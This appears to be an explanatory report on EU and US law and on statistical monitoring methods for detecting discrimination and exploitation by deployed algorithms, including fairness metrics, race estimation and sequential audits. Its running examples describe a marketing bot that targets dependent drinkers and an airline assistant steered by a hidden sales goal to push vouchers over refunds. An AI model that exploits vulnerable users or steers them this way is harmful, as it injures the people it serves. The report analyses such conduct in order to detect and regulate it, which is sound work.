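No general law in the European Union or the United States clearly stops the imaginary drinks retailer from sending vouchers to dependent drinkers, and none requires it to check whether its bot does this. Discrimination law protects listed groups, which may not include addicts. Consumer law protects everybody, but often only against deception or substantial injury. Most duties to monitor apply to other uses of software, such as hiring and lending, and the main European ones don't start until December 2027.

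### The European ban on exploiting vulnerabilities

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has banned a short list of practices since February 2025. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, published in the same month, divide the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

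- A company sells the AI system or uses it.
- The system exploits a vulnerability that comes from one of the listed grounds.
- This has the aim or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour.
- The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The retailer uses the bot, and the bot probably distorts behaviour enough to meet the legal test, since its vouchers often prompt dependent customers to place extra orders. The law does not require anyone to have intended this. Whether the harm is significant depends on how much of it a court adds together. One bottle may do little damage, but the Commission counts cumulative effects and accepts that a harm that is minor for most people may be significant for a vulnerable person.

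Article 5(1)(b) doesn't list addiction among its grounds, and the Commission says the article excludes all unlisted groups. Its guidelines treat addiction mainly as a harm. For example, when a game gets children addicted through unpredictable rewards, the vulnerability it exploits is their age.

A lawyer could argue that a dependent drinker has a disability, which in the Act includes long-term mental impairments that hinder a person's full participation in society. Someone with severe alcoholism may well qualify, but a customer who drinks too much every evening and still holds down a job probably doesn't, although she may be just as profitable to target.

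A gambler might qualify because of his debts, since the Commission accepts that over-indebtedness can be a specific economic situation. But his susceptibility must result from that situation, so if he is in debt because he gambles, the casino could argue that it exploited his addiction and not his debts. Poor borrowers have a stronger claim, because the Commission's examples of banned practices include an algorithm that aims adverts for predatory financial products at desperate people in low-income postcodes.

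Article 5(1)(a) may also protect addicts. It bans manipulative and deceptive techniques that appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, whoever that person is. The Commission says this may cover manipulation that exploits weaknesses the law does not list. Its example is a hidden system that infers shoppers' emotions and offers them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy. The imaginary casino's free bet, timed to catch an addict as he leaves, is similar. An openly labelled wine voucher is a weaker case because it hides only the reason the customer got it, and the Commission accepts that personalised advertising is not manipulative in itself.

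Galli and Novelli would solve the problem by reading "specific social situation" more broadly. They see vulnerability in all dealings between people and AI systems, to a degree that depends on the system's design. This would cover addicts more easily, but if everybody is somewhat vulnerable, courts would need another way to distinguish the casino from a music recommender. The Commission's guidelines don't bind the courts, and no judge seems to have ruled on whether addiction counts.

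An older EU law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, may help a dependent drinker more. The European Commission notes that it does not require the harm to be significant. It protects groups that are especially vulnerable for reasons such as mental infirmity, if the trader could reasonably foresee the effect on them. Under the directive, one sign of an aggressive practice is that the trader knowingly exploits a misfortune grave enough to impair the customer's judgement. The retailer would presumably answer that it did not know who was dependent.

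### Monitoring high-risk systems

The AI Act requires monitoring of systems it classes as high-risk. These include software that filters job applicants, targets job adverts, assesses creditworthiness, prices life and health insurance or decides who gets public benefits. Developers must examine their training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent and correct them. If a system keeps learning after release, they must also reduce the risk that biased results feed back into its training. After the sale, developers must keep collecting and analysing data on how the system performs, and the businesses that use it must also monitor its operation.

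These duties cover hiring software like Workday's, and perhaps Facebook's delivery of job adverts. A wine shop's marketing bot isn't on the list of covered systems, so nobody would have to monitor it.

The duties were to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses above, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. The duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as machinery start in August 2028.

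The Omnibus also made it easier to look for bias. Checking for racial bias requires data on race, but EU privacy law tightly restricts the use of such sensitive data. The Act already let developers of high-risk systems use it to detect and correct bias, under safeguards. According to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a new Article 4a extends this permission to others. The drinks retailer may now be able to check its discounts by race. It is less clear whether it could use health data to find out if its vouchers go to alcoholics, because the permission concerns bias, and exploitation may not count as bias.

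Checking a system for discrimination can create liability as well as reduce it. The Commission says that accidental bias against poor people is not automatically exploitation, but that it becomes exploitation if a company knows that its system unlawfully discriminates against them, knows that significant harm is likely and does nothing. That could tempt a company not to check. But the Commission also asks whether the company could have foreseen the harm and took reasonable precautions, so ignorance is a poor defence when a simple check would have revealed the problem.

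### Profiled adverts on platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's law on online intermediaries such as social networks and marketplaces. It bans platforms from targeting adverts through profiling that uses sensitive data, including health data. It also bans them from showing adverts based on profiling to users they know with reasonable certainty to be children.

The rule on health data would stop Facebook from offering advertisers an audience of alcoholics. It is less clear whether the rule would stop a look-alike audience based on the retailer's heaviest buyers, which can be built without a health field. That depends on whether the inference behind such an audience counts as health data, and British courts still have to decide a similar question in *RTM v Bonne Terre*. The rule doesn't cover the retailer's own emails, because a shop that sells only its own stock is not a platform.

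Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess, at least once a year, whether their systems create serious risks, including discrimination and harm to people's mental health. They must then reduce those risks. This is probably the closest EU law comes to requiring companies to look for exploitation. But the duty concerns risks across a whole platform, so a company could meet it without examining how its system treats people with a gambling problem.

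### How disparate impact works in the United States

American law on unintended discrimination goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high-school diploma and passing test scores for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black workers than white ones, and the company couldn't show that they were related to the work. The Supreme Court held that the requirements were illegal even if nobody had meant to discriminate.

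In a modern case, the plaintiff first shows that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is necessary for the job. If it succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that another practice would serve the employer as well with a smaller disparity. In the earlier women's-college example, the women would point to the gap in interviews, and the employer would lose at the second step because the type of college had no bearing on ability.

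The doctrine suits machine learning, where disparities often arise without intent. But federal disparate-impact law applies mainly to jobs, housing and, until this year, credit. It would not stop the drinks retailer from withholding discounts from mostly Black districts if nobody intended a racial difference. EU law would probably prohibit this, because its ban on indirect race discrimination covers the sale of goods.

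American discrimination law does little to help addicts. The Americans with Disabilities Act can cover alcoholism, but it expressly excludes compulsive gambling. It is also designed for people whom a business turns away or serves worse than others, not for customers who get too many offers.

### The federal retreat since April 2025

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which calls for ending disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". An order can't repeal a statute, and Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, so private lawsuits such as *Mobley v. Workday* continue. But the order controls what federal agencies enforce, and they have been rewriting their rules. The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for recipients of federal money in December 2025. *Education Department Scraps Longstanding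 Discrimination Rules* (Walsh and Sawchuk, 2026) reports that the Education Department did the same in July 2026.

The law on lending has changed most. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate, and its implementing regulation, Regulation B, had included an "effects test" (disparate impact) since 1977. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule removing the test, effective 21 July. Under the new wording, as given in Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026), a neutral criterion is now illegal only if someone designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to favour or disadvantage a protected group.

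That exception does little about proxies that a machine learning model finds by itself. A lender's model might learn that people who use certain shops repay less often, and those shops might serve mostly Black customers. Because nobody intended the shops to be a proxy for race, the lender could presumably keep using that proxy under the new rule, even if it did not improve the forecast.

Two lawsuits are challenging the change. The plaintiffs in the first, filed in Washington in May, include SolasAI, which has a commercial interest in the old rule because it sells software for finding bias in credit models. They argue that the Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" protected traits, a phrase similar to wording that the Supreme Court read in *Griggs* as covering effects. The CFPB replies that nothing in the Act's text authorises claims based on effects. According to Mondaq's *Lawsuit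 Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* (2026), the plaintiffs didn't ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and the last written argument is due on 12 January 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community group filed the second lawsuit on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement for the plaintiffs' lawyers. The new rule was still in force in November.

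Housing law has changed less. HUD (2026), the federal housing department, proposed in January to remove its disparate-impact rules and leave the question to the courts. In August it still described this as a proposal. Nixon Peabody's *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026) explains that even if HUD goes ahead, tenants and buyers can rely on court precedent, including a 2015 Supreme Court decision. But they will have less help from HUD, which told its staff in September 2025 to prioritize intentional discrimination. NFHA (2026), a fair-housing group, says the department had already announced that it would not enforce disparate-impact claims at all.

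Some states are moving the other way. Fourteen state attorneys general declared in September 2026 that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association is asking a federal court to strike down.

### Deceptive and unfair business practices

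The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive or unfair practices in most industries, whoever the victim is. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they can't reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

The drinks bot deceives nobody, so the FTC would have to prove unfairness. It could add up the injuries to all 50 dependent customers, and the vouchers do those customers little good. The retailer would argue that anyone can delete an email or unsubscribe. The FTC would have to answer that a person with an addiction can't reasonably avoid a well-timed offer, and it is hard to predict whether a judge would agree. Customers can't sue under this law themselves, so the FTC would have to choose to bring the case.

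The law applies more easily to the airline assistant that pushed a voucher over a larger refund. Under the reasoning in the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (July 2026), a company may be deceiving consumers if it steers an AI system's output against their reasonable expectations. A hidden sales goal seems to fit that description, though the airline might avoid liability by disclosing it.

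The FTC made its proposal in response to state laws such as Colorado's AI Act, which the FTC (2026) accuses of coercing companies into altering their models' output for ideological reasons. The agency also claims that federal law overrides such laws where they conflict. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital-rights group, replied that the FTC has no power to displace state laws that Congress left alone, and that the proposal would make the agency a judge of which AI output is accurate enough. If the FTC's view prevails, a developer could face a federal complaint for correcting a biased model to comply with state law.

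### State laws on decisions and prices

State rules on automated decisions mostly concern discrimination. Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, or to use zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. California's employment regulations have covered automated systems since October 2025. They require employers to keep the relevant records for four years, and allow a court to consider whether the employer tested for bias. This gives employers a reason to test but doesn't require it, whereas New York City's law requires audits of hiring tools.

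Laws on personalised prices protect every customer, so an addict doesn't have to show that she belongs to a protected group. Since November 2025, businesses in New York State have had to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. Mondaq's *New Jersey’s Fair Price Protection Act Prohibits Surveillance Pricing For Groceries* (2026) describes how other states have banned the practice for some goods. New Jersey's ban starts in August 2027 and covers only groceries and related products. Connecticut's starts in July 2027 and covers retailers and delivery services. Many other online businesses there will have to display the words "THIS PRICE WAS INCREASED USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA".

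Cities have gone further. New York's council voted 44 to 5 on 12 November 2026 to ban individual prices based on personal data, with penalties of up to $1,000 per violation. Wilkins reports in *New York City Fights 'Predatory Corporate Tactics' With Ban on Surveillance Pricing* that the mayor supports the ban and that Seattle passed one first, in September.

Pricing laws aim to protect customers from paying too much, but a dependent drinker may be offered a discount. Connecticut's ban exempts many discounts, loyalty schemes and offers to keep or win back customers, according to National Law Review's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*. These exemptions make sense for most shoppers, but they could also cover late-night vouchers sent to a dependent drinker. The FTC's proposed statement on personalised pricing, published in August 2026, also concerns prices based on what a seller thinks a customer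 is willing to spend.

The table applies the main rules to the bot's two faults.

| Rule | Discounts that mostly miss Black districts | Vouchers aimed at dependent drinkers | Duty to monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on exploiting vulnerabilities | Not usually | Only if dependence counts as a disability | No, but precautions help the company's defence |
| EU high-risk rules | Marketing not covered | Marketing not covered | Yes, for hiring, credit and similar uses |
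| EU equality and consumer law | Probably illegal | Possibly illegal | No general duty |
| US disparate impact | Shops not covered | Not covered | No |
| FTC's unfairness power | Doubtful | Possibly, if the injury is unavoidable | No |
| State pricing laws | Discounts often exempt | Discounts often exempt | No |

### Should the duties be broader?

Critics of disparate impact argue that it pushes organisations to consider race to avoid being sued. Mortgage lenders say New Jersey's rule forces them towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids, according to Romero (2026) in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*. The Education Department gave similar reasons for dropping its own disparate-impact rules, and added that they caused confusion and raised compliance costs, Higher Ed Dive reported in *Education Department rescinds disparate impact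 regulations*.

This objection is strong when the only way to close a gap is to treat individuals differently by race, but there is often another way. Changing the hospital tool's target from cost to illness, for example, reduced the bias without using patients' race. But someone had to measure the racial gap to discover that the target was wrong, and a rule that forbids only intentional discrimination gives a company no reason to measure it.

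The main difficulty in forbidding exploitation is defining who is vulnerable. A broad duty to protect vulnerable customers could make ordinary advertising risky, and a small shop may be unable to recognise an alcoholic. Legislators can avoid some of these problems by regulating a practice instead of defining a group. Schwartz (2026) supports that approach for prices in *Yes to California's Bill to Ban Surveillance Pricing*, and treats surveillance pricing as one result of companies' growing collection of personal data. But banning a practice also stops harmless or helpful uses of it, such as charging a poorer customer less, unless the law exempts them. Those exemptions then allow offers like the retailer's vouchers.

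Monitoring itself reduces privacy. To find out whether its bot targets alcoholics, the retailer would have to identify its alcoholic customers, and a dishonest marketing director could use the same list to target them. Britain's gambling code nonetheless requires betting companies to look for customers at risk. This requirement is easier to justify in an industry where the danger is well known.

A narrower duty could apply only to companies that already rank customers by how strongly they respond to offers. Such a company has chosen to study its customers closely, so it has a weak argument that it can't be expected to know about their problems. The retailer would first check whether the orders of the 50 people at the top of its list look like those of someone who can't stop buying.

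## How can monitoring reveal discrimination or exploitation?

Monitoring means continually measuring what a deployed system does and to whom, with a rule for when somebody must intervene. An audit happens once or periodically, so it can miss a fault introduced by the next software update. Monitoring can reveal discrimination if the operator knows or can estimate each person's group and has decided what counts as equal treatment. Exploitation is harder to find because the customers it harms are usually few and look like good customers, and the sales department could make money from a list of them.

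### From the record to the off switch

Besides its sales, the drinks retailer would have to record what the bot did for each customer each evening, which score the choice was based on, and what the customer did next. The records must include customers who got nothing, or the retailer will never notice the districts it neglects. They must also include the model version, because a gap that appears in March may have started with an update in February.

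The company can use those records to look for discrimination by comparing protected groups, and for exploitation by comparing customers who show signs of dependence with customers who don't. It should decide beforehand how large a difference will trigger an alarm, because a manager who sets the threshold after seeing the results can find a reason to wait. It also needs a named person who can pause the bot and whose bonus doesn't depend on the bot's sales.

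British betting companies already have to do something like this. The Gambling Commission's *Customer interaction guidance* (2022), in force in a revised version since October 2023, requires online operators to monitor every customer from the moment an account opens. They must use at least seven kinds of indicator:

- how much the customer spends
- patterns in that spending, such as large deposits on payday
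- time spent gambling
- betting behaviour, such as chasing losses
- what the customer tells staff
- use of tools such as deposit limits
- account problems, such as failed deposits.

Each of these can supply a *marker of harm*, a recorded behaviour that the operator treats as a sign that gambling is harming the customer. The operator's response must increase with the number and strength of the markers, from a pop-up message to phone calls, spending limits and finally closing the account. If the markers are strong, the operator must stop direct marketing and new bonuses, and must automate part of its response so that customers don't have to wait for staff.

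The operator defines "strong", which is a large loophole. The rules are also unclear about how much human checking is needed. They require operators to review automated decisions manually in each customer's case, but the law firm Harris Hagan reads this as applying only when a customer contests the decision. Records also don't help customers if nobody acts on them. In one case the Gambling Commission describes, a customer mentioned a recent bereavement and trouble with gambling, but the operator kept offering bonuses.

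### Three measures of equal treatment

The simplest measure of discrimination is the *selection-rate ratio*, which divides one group's rate of favorable decisions by another's. In the earlier hiring example with two proxies, 36% of women and 90% of men got interviews, so the ratio is 0.4. American employment regulators traditionally treated anything below 0.8 as a warning sign. Calculating the ratio requires only each person's group and the decision they received, but it ignores any real difference in qualifications between the groups.

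The *equal error rates* test takes such differences into account. The false positive rate is the share of people without some property whom the system flags as having it. The false negative rate is the share of people with the property whom the system fails to flag. The system passes if each rate is the same across all groups.

*Calibration* requires that people with the same score have the same outcomes on average, whatever their group. The hospital's tool passed this test for cost but failed it for illness. If a system only flags people or doesn't, its flags must be equally likely to be right in each group.

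A system can be calibrated across groups without having equal error rates, and this difference led to a famous dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been classed as high-risk. The manufacturer replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both races. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, examined the data on 6,150 defendants and found that both claims were correct.

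An imaginary tool shows how that can happen. In each group, it flags 60% of the people who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged and will reoffend | 300 (60% of flagged) | 120 (60% of flagged) |
| Flagged but won't reoffend | 200 of 500 (40%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |

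A flag means the same thing in both groups, yet a harmless person in group A is four times as likely to get one. Chouldechova gives the general relation. If *p* is the base rate (the share of the group who reoffend), PPV is the share of flags that are right, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, then

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If a tool has the same positive predictive value and the same false negative rate for two groups with different base rates, its false positive rates for those groups must differ. In the COMPAS data, the recorded base rates of reoffending were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. At those base rates, an imaginary tool with a positive predictive value of 60% and a false negative rate of 40% would have false positive rates of 42% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants.

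The tool's owner could equalise the error rates between the groups by changing whom the tool flags. If it wrongly flagged 20% of the harmless people in each group and still caught 60% of the others, 75% of flags in group A would be right but only 43% in group B. A judge who trusted flags equally in both groups would then be too harsh on group B.

### Why no cleverer score escapes the conflict

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores between 0 and 1. Their version of equal error rates requires that people who will reoffend get the same average score in each group, and that people who won't reoffend do too. The proof is short. Let *x* be the average score of those who will reoffend and *y* the average score of those who won't. If the score is calibrated, a group's average score must equal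 its base rate *p*, so

*p* = *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*, which rearranges to *p*/(1 − *p*) = *y*/(1 − *x*).

If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, the right-hand side is the same, so the base rates must be equal. The only exception is a perfect score, where *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, which makes the division impossible. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that coming close to meeting all the conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The result applies to human judges as much as to software.

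An operator therefore has to choose based on how the system's mistakes affect people. If a flag leads to a fraud investigation, the main risk to innocent claimants is a false positive. Good job applicants are most at risk from false negatives, though an employer can rarely count the good applicants it rejected. Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, and that a tool can pass a statistical test and still harm people unfairly.

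The base rates may also be wrong. Reoffending in such data usually means a new arrest. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, a score calibrated to arrests will overstate that group's risk of reoffending.

Correcting one measure of fairness can badly worsen another, so an operator that monitors only the first would miss the damage. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, trained models to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. An ordinary model selected men and women as high earners at rates 17.2 percentage points apart, and the share of actual high earners it recognised differed by 7.5 points between the sexes. A version trained to equalise the selection rates cut the first gap to 0.4 points but widened the second to 32.3.

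### When nobody recorded race

All these measures require knowing which group each person belongs to, and operators often lack this information. American lenders, for example, generally may not collect data on applicants' race, although the law forbids them to discriminate on that basis.

The usual substitute is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates race from a person's surname and address using census tables. For each racial group, it multiplies how common the surname is in that group by the group's share of the neighbourhood. If a neighbourhood is 25% Black and 75% white, and a surname is three times as common among Black people as among white people, the two products are equal (3 × 25 = 1 × 75), so BISG estimates a 50% chance that a resident with that surname is Black.

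The estimates contain errors. *STRATA* (2025), which proposes another method, cites an error rate of 15.1% among Florida voters and a finding that such errors can bias measured gaps in small-business loan approvals by up to 43%. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) explains that one cause is the census, which often undercounts minorities and leaves many of their rarer surnames out of its tables.

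Discrimination can go undetected even when the probabilities used to infer race are correct. For example, suppose a lender has 50 Black and 50 white applicants, and their names and addresses give each of them a 50% chance of being Black. The lender approves 30 of the Black applicants and 40 of the white ones, or 60% and 80%. The common way to use BISG counts every applicant as half Black and half white, so it estimates a 70% approval rate for both groups. Real names and addresses are more informative, so in practice the estimated gap is usually too small but not zero.

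When race is not recorded and has to be inferred, the measured disparity can be much smaller than the real one. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) tested the standard method on North Carolina's voter file, which does record race. Black voters were 54.6 percentage points more likely than white voters to be registered Democrats, but the standard method put the gap at 24.1 points. The paper's improved method put it at 48.5.

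The improved method assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same place. This assumption is reasonable for party registration, but it fails if a system reacts to the name itself, as some language models did in the hiring experiments. McCartan and colleagues suggest that the standard method's assumptions are more plausible for a manager who reads applications on paper. A monitor therefore needs some idea of how the discrimination might work before choosing a method to measure it, and should not take a small estimated gap as proof of fairness.

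### Checking continually without inflating false alarms

A monitor needs a rule for when a gap between groups is too large to ignore, because some gap will nearly always appear by chance and people stop responding to alarms after a few false ones. A standard significance test, run once on a fair system, has a fixed chance of a false alarm, usually 5%. If the test is run on new data each month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46% (1 − 0.95¹²).

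Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, solve this by imagining a gambler who suspects the system of bias. She starts with £1. In each round she sees one decision about a white applicant and one about a Black applicant, and before seeing them she stakes some of her money on the white applicant doing better. If she stakes 40% and only the white applicant gets an interview, her money grows by 40%. If only the Black applicant does, it shrinks by 40%, and if both or neither do, it stays the same. In symbols, each round multiplies her money by

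1 + λ(*Y*₀ − *Y*₁),

where λ is the stake and *Y* is 1 for an interview and 0 for a rejection. A negative λ is a bet in the other direction.

If the system interviews both groups at the same rate, she is as likely to win as to lose, and her expected wealth stays at £1 however long she plays. Her chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 1 in 20, because a greater chance would give her an expected wealth above £1. A monitor who raises the alarm at £20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, even if he checks her wealth after every decision. To keep the chance of a false alarm to at most α, he sets the threshold at £1/α.

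If the system is biased, the gambler's money tends to grow. With true interview rates of 50% and 30%, she will typically reach £20 after about 73 pairs of decisions if she always stakes 40% of her money. With rates of 50% and 40%, even the best fixed stake takes about 300 pairs, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the evidence needed. In practice she doesn't know the rates, so she starts by staking nothing and adjusts her stake as results come in, which takes longer.

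The method can also be set to ignore gaps too small to matter. The gambler deducts the tolerated gap from her winnings in each round and plays two games, one for bias in each direction, with the threshold raised to £40. The method still works when the software is updated. In one experiment, Chugg and colleagues replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 rounds, and the test detected the change while keeping false alarms within the intended limit. Repeating an ordinary test without correction produced far more false alarms than intended. The standard correction made the ordinary test slower, and after the switch even the corrected test sometimes exceeded the limit.

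But the gambler may miss a gap that opens only briefly, and her failure to get rich doesn't prove that the system is fair.

Pitsiorlas and colleagues designed a test that can also clear a system if the gap between groups is within a set tolerance, such as 5 percentage points. When the true gap in selection rates was 17.2 points, the test detected the violation after an average of 191 decisions. When the gap was 9.2 points, the average was 2,349, and a quarter of the trials were still inconclusive after 4,000. Differences in error rates were even harder to assess. In one case, the rates at which the model recognised high earners differed by 7.5 points between the two groups, and 80% of trials ended inconclusively. Letting the auditor see the model's internal scores as well as its decisions sped up the test for selection rates, but didn't reliably help with error rates. Unlike Chugg and colleagues,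 Pitsiorlas and colleagues don't claim an exact limit on false alarms.

A business with millions of customers can easily reach these numbers, but a small employer that fills 30 jobs a year may never make enough decisions to detect anything except flagrant bias.

### Revenue from customers with markers of harm

A test for discrimination compares how a system treats groups that existed before it did. To find exploitation, the operator has to work out who is vulnerable, usually from the same behaviour that makes those people profitable. The operator can start by tracking how much revenue comes from customers who show signs of harm.

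FDJ United, a European gambling company, publishes a quarterly figure for the share of its online revenue that comes from players it classes as high-risk. According to the company's *Responsible Gaming*, the share was 3.2% in the first quarter of 2025 and 2.9% in the second. The company says its aim is zero.

This measure is weak because it counts only the people the company identifies. SBG never flagged RTM as high-risk, so his losses would have counted as harmless revenue. A company that flagged nobody could report that it had already reached zero. An outside benchmark helps. The Gambling Commission requires operators to check that they contact at least as many customers about their gambling as published rates of problem gambling would suggest.

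The figure can also change for reasons unrelated to how the company treats people. Kindred, now part of FDJ United, reported a fall from 3.1% to 2.7% in the year to the end of 2024, and InterGame's *Kindred reports marked decline in high risk revenue* lists the company's departure from some countries among the reasons. The figure also depends on how the company defines high-risk. Kindred included everyone who barred themselves from its sites for more than six months, but InterGame's *Kindred revenue from high risk players falls in Q2* quotes a spokesman saying that some of them did so for other reasons.

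Revenue is also an imprecise sign of targeting, as with the alcohol industry's figures. If the retailer in the earlier example mailed a voucher to all 1,000 drinks customers, dependent drinkers would receive 5% of the vouchers and provide 44% of the extra margin. The bot sends all its vouchers to dependent drinkers. The retailer would therefore learn more about targeting by tracking who gets the offers than who provides the money.

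### Reading the strategies at the top of the list

A marketing system may choose among thousands of strategies, too many for anyone to review. Beale and colleagues recommend ranking a large sample by the system's profit estimates and inspecting only the top few by hand, because their theory predicts that unethical strategies will cluster at the top.

A reviewer at the drinks retailer might read the top 50 and find one that sends a discount after 11 p.m. to customers whose last three orders came within a week. She can see what is wrong with it without a statistical test, but, as with the casino's free bets, she needs to see who will get the message as well as what it says.

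The inspection also gives a rough estimate of how common such strategies are overall. If *p̂* is the share of the top strategies that the reviewer finds unethical, and Υ is the unethical odds ratio defined earlier, the estimated share of all strategies is

η̂ = *p̂* / [(1 − *p̂*)Υ + *p̂*].

If she objects to 20 of the 50 strategies, *p̂* is 0.4. The estimate is then about 6% if Υ is 10, but 25% if Υ is 2. Because Υ is unknown for real businesses, the estimate is much less useful than the 20 strategies themselves.

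This method suits systems whose strategies a person can read. But many models produce only a score for each customer, without a readable rule. The reviewer can look at the order histories of the customers with the highest scores, but she may not be able to tell a dependent drinker from someone who hosts many parties.

### Changing one fact

A paired test, like the hiring and airline experiments, changes one fact about a person and compares what the system does in each case. Everything else is the same, so a consistent difference must come from the changed fact. Revenue figures and a reading of strategies cannot establish that cause.

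An operator can use the betting method to decide when to stop testing. With the invented rates used earlier for the airline assistant (24% of replies exploiting a shortage of money and 13% exploiting comfort), a gambler with the best fixed stake would typically need about 150 pairs of messages before stopping. The operator could run those overnight after every update.

Paired tests are harder when a system responds to months of behaviour instead of a sentence. Outsiders would have to open accounts and imitate dependent drinkers for half a year, but the retailer could copy real customers' records, change the timing of the orders, and see what the bot would send.

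The tester also has to guess which fact about a user changes the system's behaviour. A test that changed "anxious" to "calm" could have missed the simulated chatbot that harmed users whose favourite colour was red. Paired tests therefore work best for confirming suspicions raised by the other two methods.

### A hundred conversations, and 650 flags

Many companies check a chatbot by reading a random sample of its conversations. If the chatbot harms 2% of its users in 90% of their conversations, and everyone uses it equally often, then 1.8% of all conversations are harmful. The chance that a random sample of 100 conversations contains no harmful ones is 0.982¹⁰⁰, or about 16%. The sample will most likely contain one or two, which a reviewer could easily dismiss as accidents.

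Reading 165 conversations would raise the chance of finding at least one harmful conversation to 95%, but it wouldn't show that the harmful conversations all involve the same few people. Sampling users is better. A reviewer who reads five conversations from each of 149 users also has a 95% chance of including somebody the chatbot harms, and she will usually find that four or five of that person's five conversations are harmful. She has to read 745 conversations instead of 165, but she can then see an obvious pattern where a single harmful conversation would have looked like an accident.

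Software can reduce how much people have to read, whether it looks for exploitative replies, like the conversation detectors described earlier, or for vulnerable customers. But when the cases it looks for are rare, it can raise many false alarms. For example, if 2% of 10,000 customers are vulnerable, a detector that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everybody else will flag 160 vulnerable customers and 490 others.

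| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Not vulnerable | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

Only about one in four flags is correct, even though the detector sounds accurate. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would make 62% of flags correct, but a stricter detector would probably miss more than 40 of the vulnerable customers.

The harm from false alarms depends on what happens to flagged customers. Closing 650 accounts would be unfair to the 490 people wrongly flagged. If the 650 are only left off a mailing list, the 490 miss a discount they may not have wanted, and the drinks retailer loses nothing, because its vouchers lose money on ordinary customers. It therefore makes sense to increase the response in steps, as the gambling rules require. An operator can act mildly on weak evidence and save drastic measures for customers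 whom a person has checked.

### Who else might use the list?

All this requires watching people closely. The retailer has to analyse its customers' drinking, a chatbot company has to let somebody read conversations with people in crisis, and a lender has to guess its applicants' race. The Gambling Commission limits the intrusion somewhat. It doesn't expect operators to screen every customer for every kind of vulnerability, such as bereavement or illness, but it does expect them to act on what they already know.

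Monitoring for bias requires only the totals for each group, so estimates of race need not stay attached to individuals. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) describes an attempt to measure bias while protecting the privacy of LinkedIn's members. It also reports the criticism that the method's racial categories are too broad to reveal some groups that fare badly. Finer categories would reveal more, but people would be easier to identify because each group would be smaller.

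A vulnerability score can't be reduced to totals in this way, because protecting a customer requires knowing which customer to protect. A retailer could use the same score to exploit that customer. Suppose the 200 vulnerable customers in the table are dependent drinkers and the earlier voucher figures apply, so the retailer makes £8 on each dependent customer and loses 40p on each ordinary one. Mailing all 10,000 customers would lose £2,320, so a retailer that couldn't tell them apart would send nothing. Mailing only the 650 flagged customers would make £1,084, even though about three-quarters of them aren't dependent drinkers.

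A rule that operators may use the score only to reduce marketing would prevent this. Britain's gambling code comes close for the customers in most danger, since operators must stop marketing to anyone with strong markers of harm. For weaker markers, they need only reduce it "where appropriate", so they may still send offers to customers they know to be at some risk.

An inspector can check whether a company keeps to such a rule by comparing customers who score just above the threshold with those just below it. The two groups are nearly alike, so if the company follows the rule, the number of offers should fall sharply at the threshold. If the number rises instead, somebody is probably using the score to sell.

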